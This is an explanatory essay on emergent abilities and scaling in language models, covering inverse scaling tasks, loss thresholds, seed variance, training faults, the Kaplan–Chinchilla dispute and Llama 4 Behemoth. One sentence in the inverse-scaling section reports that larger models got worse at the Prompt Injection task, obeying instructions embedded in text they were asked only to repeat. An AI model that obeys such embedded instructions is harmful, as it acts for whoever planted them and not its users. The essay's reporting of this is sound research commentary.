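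Later in 2022, researchers at Google had PaLM write out its reasoning before answering, and it beat chance on several of the 45 tasks. These included Web of Lies, which involves working out who is telling the truth in a chain of accusations, and Tracking Shuffled Objects, which involves working out where things end up after a series of swaps. The same model had failed these tasks before, so its size had not been the obstacle. Progress on ARC took longer. GPT-4o solved only about 5% of its puzzles in 2024, and OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to reason at length, solved about three quarters of a held-out set that December.

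The benchmark may have been partly at fault for the programming result. The 45 tasks include one called Python Programming Challenge, yet OpenAI lists PaLM as solving 26% of the Python problems in HumanEval and GPT-4 as solving 67%. Rerunning the old tasks on new models is also a problem, because OpenAI found parts of BIG-Bench in GPT-4's training data and left the benchmark out of its results.

### Scores that fell before they rose

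Perhaps a falling score can start to rise, as a flat one can. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, which offered up to $100,000 for a task on which larger models do worse. The organizers tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with training compute from 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000, and none won a higher prize. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not hard for them.

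One of the winners, NeQA, inserts the word "not" into ordinary questions. A question might be what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the choices. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Larger ones connect beagles with dogs, miss the negation, and choose wrongly more often than chance. In another winner, Memo Trap, the model is told to write a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to write "fonder" instead.

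In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues at Google (2022) then ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used over four times as much compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The team suggests that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as answering the question as if the "not" were missing. Under this hypothesis, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do the real task. The decline would then be a stage on the way to the ability. The team calls the hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

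The Hindsight Neglect task fits the hypothesis well. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins. A model that has picked up the simpler rule, "it was a good bet if it won", gets the answer wrong. Scores fell with size in the earlier models, but rose again in the largest version of PaLM and in GPT-4. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so its result doesn't show at what scale scores start to recover.

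The count of six makes the other reversals seem more convincing than they are. The PaLM curves have only four points each, and the largest model often did no better than the smallest. On Memo Trap, PaLM's score rose slightly at the largest size, enough to count as a reversal, but McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. Modus Tollens, a test of simple logic, is poor evidence in either direction because the correct answer is always "yes". GPT-4's near-perfect score might reflect better logic or merely a tendency to agree.

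In Into the Unknown, a model must choose which of two facts would help answer a question, when one of them only repeats information already in the prompt. Scores were still falling at PaLM's largest size, but GPT-4 did well. Performance can also start to decline as models grow, as it did on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model can repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying an instruction inside it. Models improved up to about 10^21 FLOP and then got worse, as they became better at following instructions in general.

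The trend in smaller models' scores is therefore weak evidence about how larger models will perform. This helps the threshold view, since an ability could still appear in larger models after scores have fallen. It also weakens any prediction that rising scores will keep rising.

Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the decline into a flat or U-shaped curve on all four tasks where PaLM had kept getting worse with scale. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that accuracy on nine of the inverse scaling tasks mostly held steady or rose as Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini reasoned for longer.

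### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score could be the average of one rising curve and one falling one. Suppose half the questions on a four-option test are easy and half are hard. As models grow, accuracy on the easy half rises from 30% to 40%, while accuracy on the hard half falls from 20% to 10% because distractors mislead the larger models more often. The overall score stays at 25%, the same as guessing, although the models have changed a good deal.

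Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that something like this happens on real benchmarks. They tested 56 models on MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 exam questions, which they divided into ten groups by how well the models below the threshold had answered them. As scale increased, performance on the hardest group fell and then recovered, while performance on the easiest group rose, dipped, and then rose for good. The two trends roughly offset each other until the second rise on the easy questions began, at about the scale where the overall score began to rise sharply. They found versions of the pattern on five other benchmarks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

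One of Wu and Lo's hard questions asks in which direction heat doesn't flow. The smaller models gave the correct option an average probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". This is the same mistake models make on NeQA, but in an ordinary exam question. Wu and Lo point to "double descent" to explain the dip on easy questions. This is a known pattern in which a model's errors on new data fall, rise and then fall again as the model grows.

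Their account may help explain why models start answering so many multiple-choice questions correctly at about the same scale. Wu and Lo also use it to forecast performance above the threshold. They fit separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and average the two. On three benchmarks, this method predicted the rise better than fitting an S-shaped curve to the overall score.

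However, Wu and Lo located each threshold by eye on a graph that already showed the rise, so they have not shown that the method can find a threshold before the rise is visible. They also chose the shapes of the curves to suit the pattern they had observed, and the curve for easy questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise or fall steeply outside the range of its data. Sorting the questions by difficulty may also create some of the divergence between the groups. Very small models spread their probabilities fairly evenly across the answer options, while somewhat larger ones put most of their probability on one. If that option happens to be wrong, the question will be sorted into the hard group, and performance on that group will then appear to fall with scale.

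### Thresholds in the loss

The best evidence for real thresholds comes from measuring models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang trained more than 30 models from scratch, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and nearly the same architecture for all of them. They tested the models on twelve benchmarks and followed the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, throughout training.

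On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At a given loss, models of different sizes did about equally well.

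The 1.5-billion-parameter model crossed the threshold too, after 3 trillion tokens. Models with up to 6 billion parameters that had seen 500 billion tokens or fewer stayed close to chance. "Too small" is therefore a loose description of a model that falls short, since a small one can make up for its size with more data. The team shows how a threshold in loss turns into one in size. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss is L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the lowest loss that any model could reach with that data and N₀ and α are constants. An ability that appears below a loss of η then requires

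N ≥ N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. With more data L∞ falls, and so does the required size.

On MMLU and C-Eval, the thresholds remained when Du and colleagues switched to continuous metrics. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answer was right.

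They did not run this check on the word problems, where the score depends on an exact final answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain part of those two thresholds. The MMLU threshold may have another explanation, because *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that MMLU scores jump when a model learns to answer in multiple-choice format, a much less interesting ability than knowing law or physics. But one of the reading tests Du and colleagues used has a similar format, and scores on it rose from the start. Format alone therefore can't account for the difference, which Du and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the questions.

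Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer. A different corpus may be easier or harder to predict, so other developers can't compare their models' loss with it. The review *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* adds that loss can be completely unrelated to ability when a task is too unlike the training data. Du and colleagues also warn that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

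### Jumps within a single training run

The gaps in size between finished models can make a smooth rise look like a jump. Researchers can avoid this by tracking one model as it learns. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked models from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and other chance elements of training.

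In one test, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave to the right number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The answer was a single token and the measure was a probability, so neither exact-match scoring nor a long answer can explain the jump.

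The team also found what had changed inside the model. Models of this kind contain many "attention heads", each of which determines how much weight to give each earlier token when predicting the next one. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, one concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. The researchers then took the attention patterns of the most important heads from the version of the model just after the jump and imposed them on the version just before it. The earlier version recovered most of the missing performance, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation that it had performed worse mainly because it lacked those patterns.

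A further experiment suggests why such patterns appear suddenly. The team trained small models to predict a row of 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits in the row before. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped, each time because the model had learned which three bits determined one position. When the researchers biased the attention towards the right bits from the start, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With rows of 32 bits, the models never learned some of the patterns. Finding the few relevant inputs is apparently hard, and gradual progress on the rest of the task doesn't make it much easier.

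Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report that a model with 3.6 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, abruptly went from producing fragments to producing whole words at a point where its loss curve showed nothing unusual. They studied only one small model, so the result is weak evidence by itself. It fits the Pythia results, in which a sudden change in one ability barely changes a loss averaged over all kinds of text.

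All these models are thousands of times smaller than the ones people make forecasts about, and copying a sequence is much simpler than doing mathematics. These models show that real jumps exist, but it is unclear how many of the abilities in the 2022 survey appeared this way.

### Identical training, different results

Baherwani and colleagues found that the ten runs at a given size acquired the same ability at very different times, and some runs of the smaller models never acquired it. At every size from 160 million parameters up, all ten runs succeeded on the repetition test, and larger models did so earlier on average.

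Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of luck in much more detail by training small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit ones, with 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle the longer numbers and a group that largely couldn't, with few in between, although the data and settings were the same. The split remained when the team replaced exact match with a continuous measure based on the loss.

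The chance that a model would be in the successful group rose gradually with size, but the typical result jumped once success became more common than failure. Developers of large models generally train one model at each size, so they will see a jump at a size that depends partly on luck.

To see how much luck matters, suppose that four successive sizes have a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of learning a skill. If we train one model at each size, these are the chances that the skill first shows up at each:

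| Size | Chance that a run succeeds | Chance that the first success comes here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 60% | 38% |
| 4 | 90% | 23% |
| None of the four | – | 3% |

Two laboratories could follow the same recipe and report thresholds several sizes apart, and both would have measured correctly.

No single-layer model, however wide, managed the longer additions, which fits the suggestion that some tasks need a minimum number of layers. Some models succeeded with only three layers, well below the number most runs needed. A skill can therefore be possible at a much smaller size than the one at which people first notice it.

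The team also tested a real language model. Because repeated full training runs would have cost too much, they took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random values, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at least roughly as well as guessing. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%. The set-up is somewhat artificial and mostly measures whether the model relearned the format.

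These results are hard to reconcile with a strict loss threshold. In the Qwen experiment, the training losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth cluster, while their losses on the MMLU questions fell into separate groups. Runs with similar training losses could therefore differ in whether they had the ability. Du and colleagues' threshold may still hold on average, or for abilities with plenty of relevant training data, but a model just past it might lack the ability by chance.

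Chance can even make average scores fall as models grow. Zhao and colleagues found this over some ranges of model size on a counting task. The average dropped only because fewer runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept getting better.

Near the threshold, a training run may fail by chance at a size where other runs would have succeeded, so one failure doesn't necessarily mean that models of that size are too small. Nobody has trained dozens of copies of a frontier model to find out how common such chance failures are at the largest scales.

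### What a testable version has to specify

The threshold view explains well why some abilities appear only in larger models than expected, and it was right about Word in Context. But unless its proponents say where the threshold is, no failure can disprove it. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP lacks an ability, they can place the threshold at 10^25, and if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP also lacks it, they can move the threshold to 10^26.

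Evidence can count against this view once its supporters say where they expect the threshold to be. Suppose they think each of the next three tenfold increases in compute has a 20% chance of being the one that produces the ability, with a 40% chance that the ability needs more compute than that or never appears. They start out 60% confident that it will arrive within three steps, and if they stay that confident after every failure, they are no longer making a forecast. Their confidence should fall to 50% (0.4/0.8) after one failure and 33% (0.2/0.6) after two. After a third, they have to admit that they were wrong about the range.

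A forecast of this kind has to specify the test, the scoring and the prompting, because changing any of them could make a failed forecast appear correct. For example, PaLM seemed unable to do the Web of Lies task until researchers prompted it to give its reasoning before its answer.

Researchers who hold this view also have to specify which quantity must cross the threshold. Compute and parameters are easy to count, but how much an ability requires depends on the training recipe. Loss is a better measure in principle, if everyone measures it on the same text. Du and colleagues suggest using a public validation set and adjusting for differences in vocabulary.

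A threshold in loss needs to be very precise to be of any use. The formula fitted to C4 web text, L(C) ≈ 1.87 + 2,415 · C^(−0.176), can be turned round to give the compute needed for a given loss:

| Loss at which the ability appears | Compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.2 | 9·10^21 |
| 2.1 | 7·10^22 |
| 2.0 | 2·10^24 |
| 1.9 | 7·10^27 |

An error of 0.1 in the threshold changes the compute required by a factor of about 8 at the top of the table and about 4,000 at the bottom. The exact values apply only to that text and that training recipe, but with any formula that has a floor, the same error has a larger effect as the loss approaches the floor. If an ability needs a loss below the floor, here 1.87, no amount of compute will produce it, and the view that scaling has met a limit replaces the threshold reading.

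Because results vary between seeds, the forecast should also give the probability that a single run will succeed. If that probability is 90%, one failure is strong evidence against the forecast. If it is 50%, one failure means little, and only after about four failures in a row does bad luck become an unlikely explanation (0.5⁴ is about 6%).

Finally, supporters should be able to point to some measure that is already changing in the models that fail. Wei and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which the smaller LaMDA models scored near chance. On all six, the loss on the correct answer improved well before the score did, but that alone did not reveal when the score would rise. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the models' probabilities for right and wrong answers at first changed together, and the score rose substantially at the scale where they began to separate. Someone who claims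 that the next model will cross a threshold could show that this gap has started to open, or that performance on the easy and hard questions is moving in opposite directions. The absence of such a signal does not rule out a jump, because in the Pythia results the probability of the right answer barely changed until the jump. But without one, a forecaster has no evidence from the model to offer.

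## The view that the training run went wrong

Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, and used about 2.7 times as much training compute. On most tests it was only slightly better. It scored 80.2% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible way to continue a description, against 78.9% for GPT-3. On a set of reading questions from school exams, it scored 47.9% against 46.8%. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with an eighth of the parameters and about two thirds of the compute, later beat it on three of the four common-sense tests for which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gives both scores. This suggests that Megatron-Turing NLG's small gains were not a sign that scaling was running out, as an observer could easily have concluded.

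On the view that the training run went wrong, a disappointing new model resembles Megatron-Turing NLG. Its nominal scale increased, but its effective training did not increase as much, because something in the run wasted part of the compute.

One way to estimate the waste is to ask how much compute a well-balanced run would have needed to reach the same loss. The formula for C4 web text used earlier gives these answers:

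| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute a balanced run would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2·10^23 | 1.9·10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0·10^23 | 2.5·10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6·10^23 | 2.9·10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9·10^23 | 5.9·10^23 |

These models were trained on different text, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that Megatron-Turing NLG wasted two thirds of its compute, and that its real advantage over GPT-3 was a factor of about 1.5.

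### Faults and the traces they leave

Some faults are easy to see in the loss curve, the graph of loss against training steps. If a bug, a numerical error or an unlucky batch of data makes one adjustment to the parameters much too large, the loss can shoot up within a few steps. Google's engineers saw dozens of these spikes while training PaLM. Each time, they restarted from a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. PaLM was nevertheless the model that finally beat chance on Word in Context, so a run with loss spikes can still succeed. A less visible fault, such as rounding that slightly weakens every update, may produce a smooth curve that is higher than it should be.

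The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, can cause either pattern. Too high a rate can make training unstable. A rate that is too low, or that stays high until the end, tends to produce a smooth curve that finishes above the forecast.

Problems with data are harder to diagnose from the loss. When a model sees the same text too often, its loss on that text keeps falling while its loss on new text levels off or rises. Duplicated or formulaic text is easy to predict, so bad data can even lower the training loss. If developers change the data partway through, the loss curve may jump only because the new text is easier or harder to predict. Leaks into the validation text are more misleading, because they make a model look better than it is. Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), in *Meta Superintelligence*, report that this happened to OpenAI during its work on GPT-4.5.

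The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, can also limit what a model learns. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) describes training as learning common patterns first and rarer, more complicated ones later, until the model runs out of capacity or noise obscures the learning signal. Adding parameters solves only the capacity problem. If noise is the cause, the larger model's curve flattens early, which looks to an outsider just like a limit to scaling.

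An unsuitable architecture may barely raise the average loss. Most tokens are predictable from the text just before them, so a model that handles distant text badly can have a fairly low loss and still fail at long chains of reasoning.

Training on too few tokens is perhaps the hardest fault to notice, because the loss curve is smooth and still falling when training ends, as it is in many healthy runs. Researchers can see the waste only by comparing the run with another that uses the same compute differently. Not every departure from 20 tokens per parameter is a fault. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, and *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) explains that developers do this on purpose, because a small model is cheaper to run once it is in service.

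### Why the 2020 scaling law favoured oversized models

GPT-3 and its successors had so few tokens per parameter partly because of a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. It dealt with how to divide a compute budget, and had the form

N* ∝ C^a

where N* is the best number of parameters for compute C. Kaplan's team put a at 0.73. With ten times the compute, developers should therefore make the model about 5.5 times larger and give it only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's Chinchilla study put a at about 0.5, so that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. The difference builds up quickly. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule makes the model about 155 times larger, and the second about 32 times.

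DeepMind suspected that the learning rate was the cause. Developers usually raise the rate during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan's team had used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens. They treated the losses partway through it as the results of shorter runs, although the rate was still high at that point. Those losses were worse than the same models would have reached on a schedule that matched the length of the shorter run.

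This diagnosis was sensible but mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters in over 900 runs. They reproduced Kaplan's result, then corrected his method one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 Kaplan's team found before adjusting for batch size.

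Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's last layer, which is a small share of the total in a large model but most of it in a very small one. Counting it lowered the exponent to 0.71. The warm-up was also too long. It lasted 1.57 billion tokens, more than some of the small models should have trained on in total, so they needed extra data to get past it. A shorter warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60. Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, only reduced it to 0.57. With Kaplan's large fixed batches, the smallest models got only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model size brought the exponent to 0.50, even without learning-rate decay.

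The three important errors all distorted the results for small models. They made the best model size at low budgets look smaller than it was, which made the fitted line too steep. Extending that line to GPT-3's budget therefore gave a model size that was far too large. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar conclusion without training any models at that scale. It used DeepMind's formula to simulate runs in Kaplan's size range, excluded the parameters that represent the vocabulary from the count, as Kaplan had, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

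Porian and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss substantially, including in their larger models, although it hardly changed the best balance between model size and training data. A bad schedule can therefore spoil a training run, but it wasn't the main reason a generation of models was oversized.

### What the corrected recipe recovered

DeepMind tested its new rule by training Chinchilla with roughly Gopher's compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and averaged 65.1% on 62 BIG-Bench tasks, compared with Gopher's 54.4%. By the C4 formula, two such models differ in loss by only about 0.03.

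GPT-3 had not improved with size on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods. Without solved examples, Gopher answered 29.5% of the questions correctly and Chinchilla 43.6%. DeepMind took this as a sign that modelling the training text better could be enough to produce large gains.

Chinchilla was an imperfect test because DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the tokenizer and the mixture of data, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and had only two comparable runs at that scale. Still, DeepMind made its forecast beforehand, based on more than 400 smaller models, and correctly predicted which of the two would perform better.

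Chinchilla's success also changes how we should read the earlier graphs of ability against size. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, which is 23 tokens per parameter for the version with 13 billion parameters and fewer than two for the one with 175 billion. The larger version used about 13 times as much compute, but by the C4 formula this was equivalent to only about 8 times as much in a balanced run. The graphs therefore partly reflect a poor balance between parameters and data, and a threshold measured on these models may be higher than the ability requires.

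But the better training recipe wasn't enough for Word in Context, which still needed a larger model. Chinchilla failed it and PaLM passed, even though PaLM was trained on as few tokens per parameter as GPT-3.

### The 14 tasks that PaLM could do with fewer parameters

The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did no better than chance. The tasks include naming a film from a row of emoji, solving cryptic crossword clues, spotting anachronisms and answering questions in Persian. Since a smaller model succeeded, the larger ones can't have failed merely because they were too small.

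Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better data, with more code and more text in languages other than English, and a better architecture that, for example, split numbers into single digits. Splitting numbers this way can't explain much, since none of the 14 tasks is mainly arithmetic. Multilingual data is a natural explanation for PaLM's performance on the Persian questions, but size mattered there too, because the 8-billion-parameter version had the same data and did not beat chance.

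The balance between model size and training data is another possible cause. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version was trained on almost 13 tokens per parameter. It used slightly less compute than GPT-3, but its effective compute under the C4 formula was about 1.5 times GPT-3's.

It is unclear whether this also applies to LaMDA, because the sources disagree about how much text Google trained it on. Wei and colleagues list 674 billion tokens, and *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists 168 billion. If the higher figure is right, LaMDA used nearly twice as much compute as the smaller PaLM and should have had a lower loss, so its failure must have had some other cause, such as its data. If the lower figure is right, LaMDA used only half as much compute as the smaller PaLM, so its failure is much less surprising.

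Nobody has tested PaLM's changes one at a time, but Wei and colleagues cite a more direct test. Researchers gave an existing model a short extra stage of pretraining that included filling in missing stretches of text and took little additional compute. The model then beat chance on several BIG-Bench tasks. Its size had not changed, so the original training must have been at least part of the problem.

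### Llama 4 Behemoth

GPT-3 and Gopher followed what their developers thought was the best recipe. With Llama 4 Behemoth, critics allege that the developers made avoidable mistakes.

Meta previewed Behemoth in April 2025, when it released two smaller models, Scout and Maverick. It called Behemoth "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and said it had served as a teacher for the other two. Behemoth was still in training, but Meta claimed it already outperformed GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics benchmarks. It had about 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token, and Meta used more than 30 trillion tokens of training data.

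By May, Meta had postponed the release because the model performed poorly in internal tests, according to TBPN Digest's news summary *Meta delays Llama 4 Behemoth as 11 of 14 researchers leave* (2025). Meta never released the model. *Llama 4*, a commentator's page of notes, says Meta abandoned it because of poor performance.

The extra compute alone gave little reason to expect a large improvement. Behemoth's training took about 5·10^25 FLOP, counting only the active parameters, which is perhaps 40% more than Meta had used for the largest Llama 3. With the exponent from the C4 formula, that increase would shrink the reducible part of the loss by about 6%. Most of any large improvement would have had to come from the new design and data, which the critics blame.

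The most detailed account comes from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres. They introduce their list of faults with "we believe" and do not say who told them.

The first alleged fault is "chunked attention". To save memory, most layers divided the text into fixed blocks, and a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. The first token of each block therefore had no context in those layers. Some other layers covered the whole text, but Patel and colleagues think these were not enough for chains of reasoning longer than a block. They add that Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

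Another explanation concerns how Behemoth divided its work. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes that Llama 4 was Meta's first "mixture of experts" family, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Usually each token goes to the experts that suit it best. Behemoth at first did the reverse, giving each expert the tokens that suited it best. This spreads the work evenly among the experts, but some tokens get several experts and others get little processing. It also works better in training than in use, because a model writing an answer produces one token at a time, so there are hardly any tokens to distribute among the experts. Meta is said to have switched to the usual method partway through training, leaving the model worse than if it had used that method from the start.

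Patel and colleagues also say that Meta changed its data source during the run, from public collections to its own web crawler, and struggled to clean the new text and remove duplicates. They add that Meta put some design choices into the full model without first testing them separately on small models.

All of this is plausible. Two of the faults, the changes of routing and data partway through training, would probably each have produced a step in the loss curve, but the account gives no loss figures. Its claim that the switch in routing made the model worse implies a comparison with a similar model trained without the switch, and it doesn't describe one.

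Meta does not appear to have confirmed any of these faults. The closest it has come is its description of Muse Spark, the model it released in April 2026 under a new research team. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta spent nine months rebuilding its methods, including architecture, optimisation and data curation, and now checks each generation of models before training a larger one. Patel and colleagues criticised these same areas, but changing them does not amount to admitting a particular mistake.

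Meta says that the new methods match Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the compute. That gain may be fairly ordinary progress for a field that was improving quickly, rather than a sign that the Llama 4 recipe was badly flawed. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* cites a study which found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves about every 3.5 months, or falls by a factor of about 11 over the year between the two releases. Parameters are not the same as training compute, so the comparison is only approximate.

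A new team built Muse Spark with new methods, so it wasn't a corrected version of Behemoth either, and Meta compared it with Maverick. The recovery was also incomplete. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muse Spark trailed two open models from around the same time, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. Behemoth may well have been a botched run, but the public evidence for this is mostly one firm's account.

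### When a fault explains the failure

The setback reading is most convincing when the loss misses its forecast and a corrected run then meets it. The reading is much weaker when the loss is on forecast, because bugs, spikes and accidents during the run would normally have raised the loss. There are two exceptions. First, the small runs used to make the forecast may share the fault, so the large run meets a forecast that was too pessimistic. Developers who scaled up with too little data, for example, could have done so for years without missing a forecast. Second, the fault may damage one ability without much effect on the average loss, as chunked attention is supposed to have done.

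Finding a fault after a disappointing result is weak evidence that the fault caused it, because successful runs have faults too. PaLM's training loss spiked many times, and the spikes would have been a persuasive explanation if PaLM had failed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a serious fault caused a failure, and that investigators will certainly find the fault if it did. If they would also find something that looks just as serious in 80% of sound runs, such a discovery raises the probability only to 56%. If they would find it in only 20% of sound runs, the probability rises to 83%.

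Supporters can make a stronger case by predicting how much a fault should have raised the loss, or which tasks it should have harmed, and then testing the prediction on small models. Porian and colleagues settled most of the argument about Kaplan's law with models of less than a billion parameters. Researchers could run a similar test for Behemoth by training two small models that differ only in chunked attention and comparing them on long problems, although this would miss a fault that appears only at large scale.

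A laboratory has an interest in blaming a disappointing model on a fault in the training run rather than a limit to scaling, because investors have more reason to pay for another run if engineers can fix the problem. Outsiders can rarely check this explanation, because companies seldom publish their training logs. Meta withheld even the number of parameters, the architecture and the training data for Muse Spark, according to *Life After Llama*. Marin, the open project that publishes its loss forecasts in advance, is an exception, but the largest of its Delphi models used about one five-hundredth of Behemoth's compute.

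## The view that scaling has met a limit

People who say that scaling has met a limit may be making any of three claims. The mildest, the cost claim, is that larger pretraining runs still improve models, but too little to justify the expense. The pretraining claim is that pretraining alone will not produce certain abilities in a model of any size, though another kind of training might. The architecture claim is that no training will produce them in a language model, so researchers need a different kind of system.

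Critics often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A disappointing result from an expensive model supports the claim that scaling costs too much for what it gains, but it doesn't show what reinforcement learning could do with the same model.

### Who holds which claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, mostly argues about cost. When GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, he wrote that scaling data and compute is "not a physical law". He said that pure scaling would hit a wall "or at least reach a point of massively diminishing returns", and that the industry had little to show for spending roughly twice the cost of the Apollo programme. A wall is a much stronger claim than diminishing returns, which still allow some progress for more money. Marcus has also argued for years that developers need to combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning,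 a position close to the architecture claim.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, thinks that scaling up pretraining has met a limit. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he wrote that training a bigger version of the same architecture on more data "is not enough". He thinks of a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one and runs it, which works well on familiar tasks. An unfamiliar task requires combining the old programs into a new one, and he thought the GPT models had no way to do this. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

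Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to promote scaling. In December 2024 he said at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as we know it would unquestionably end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. On a podcast in November 2025, he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. His position combines the cost claim with a version of the pretraining claim, and allows that language models could still improve through new methods.

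Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, argues that the limit lies in the architecture. He calls language models an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI, meaning that they are useful but lead somewhere else. He thinks that text can't teach a system how the physical world works, and he favours "world models", which learn largely from video. He also argues that if each token has a small chance of making an answer irrecoverably wrong, a long enough answer will almost always fail, by the same arithmetic as the exact-match formula p^L.

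### What a given improvement costs

The claim that further improvements take increasing amounts of compute follows fairly directly from the scaling law. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* calls OpenAI's well-known 2020 graphs deceptive because they seem to show loss falling without diminishing returns. The graphs have logarithmic axes, so each step to the right multiplies the compute.

In the formula L(C) = E + A · C^(−α), scaling can reduce only the second term. To halve that term, developers need 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.176 from the C4 web text used earlier, that is about 51 times as much. Suppose the first run costs $100 million:

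| Reducible loss, relative to the first run | Compute, relative to the first run | Cost at constant prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100 million |
| 1/2 | 51 | $5.1 billion |
| 1/4 | 2,600 | $260 billion |
| 1/8 | 135,000 | $14 trillion |

Each halving costs the same multiple, but equal steps in the loss itself cost more and more as it nears the floor.

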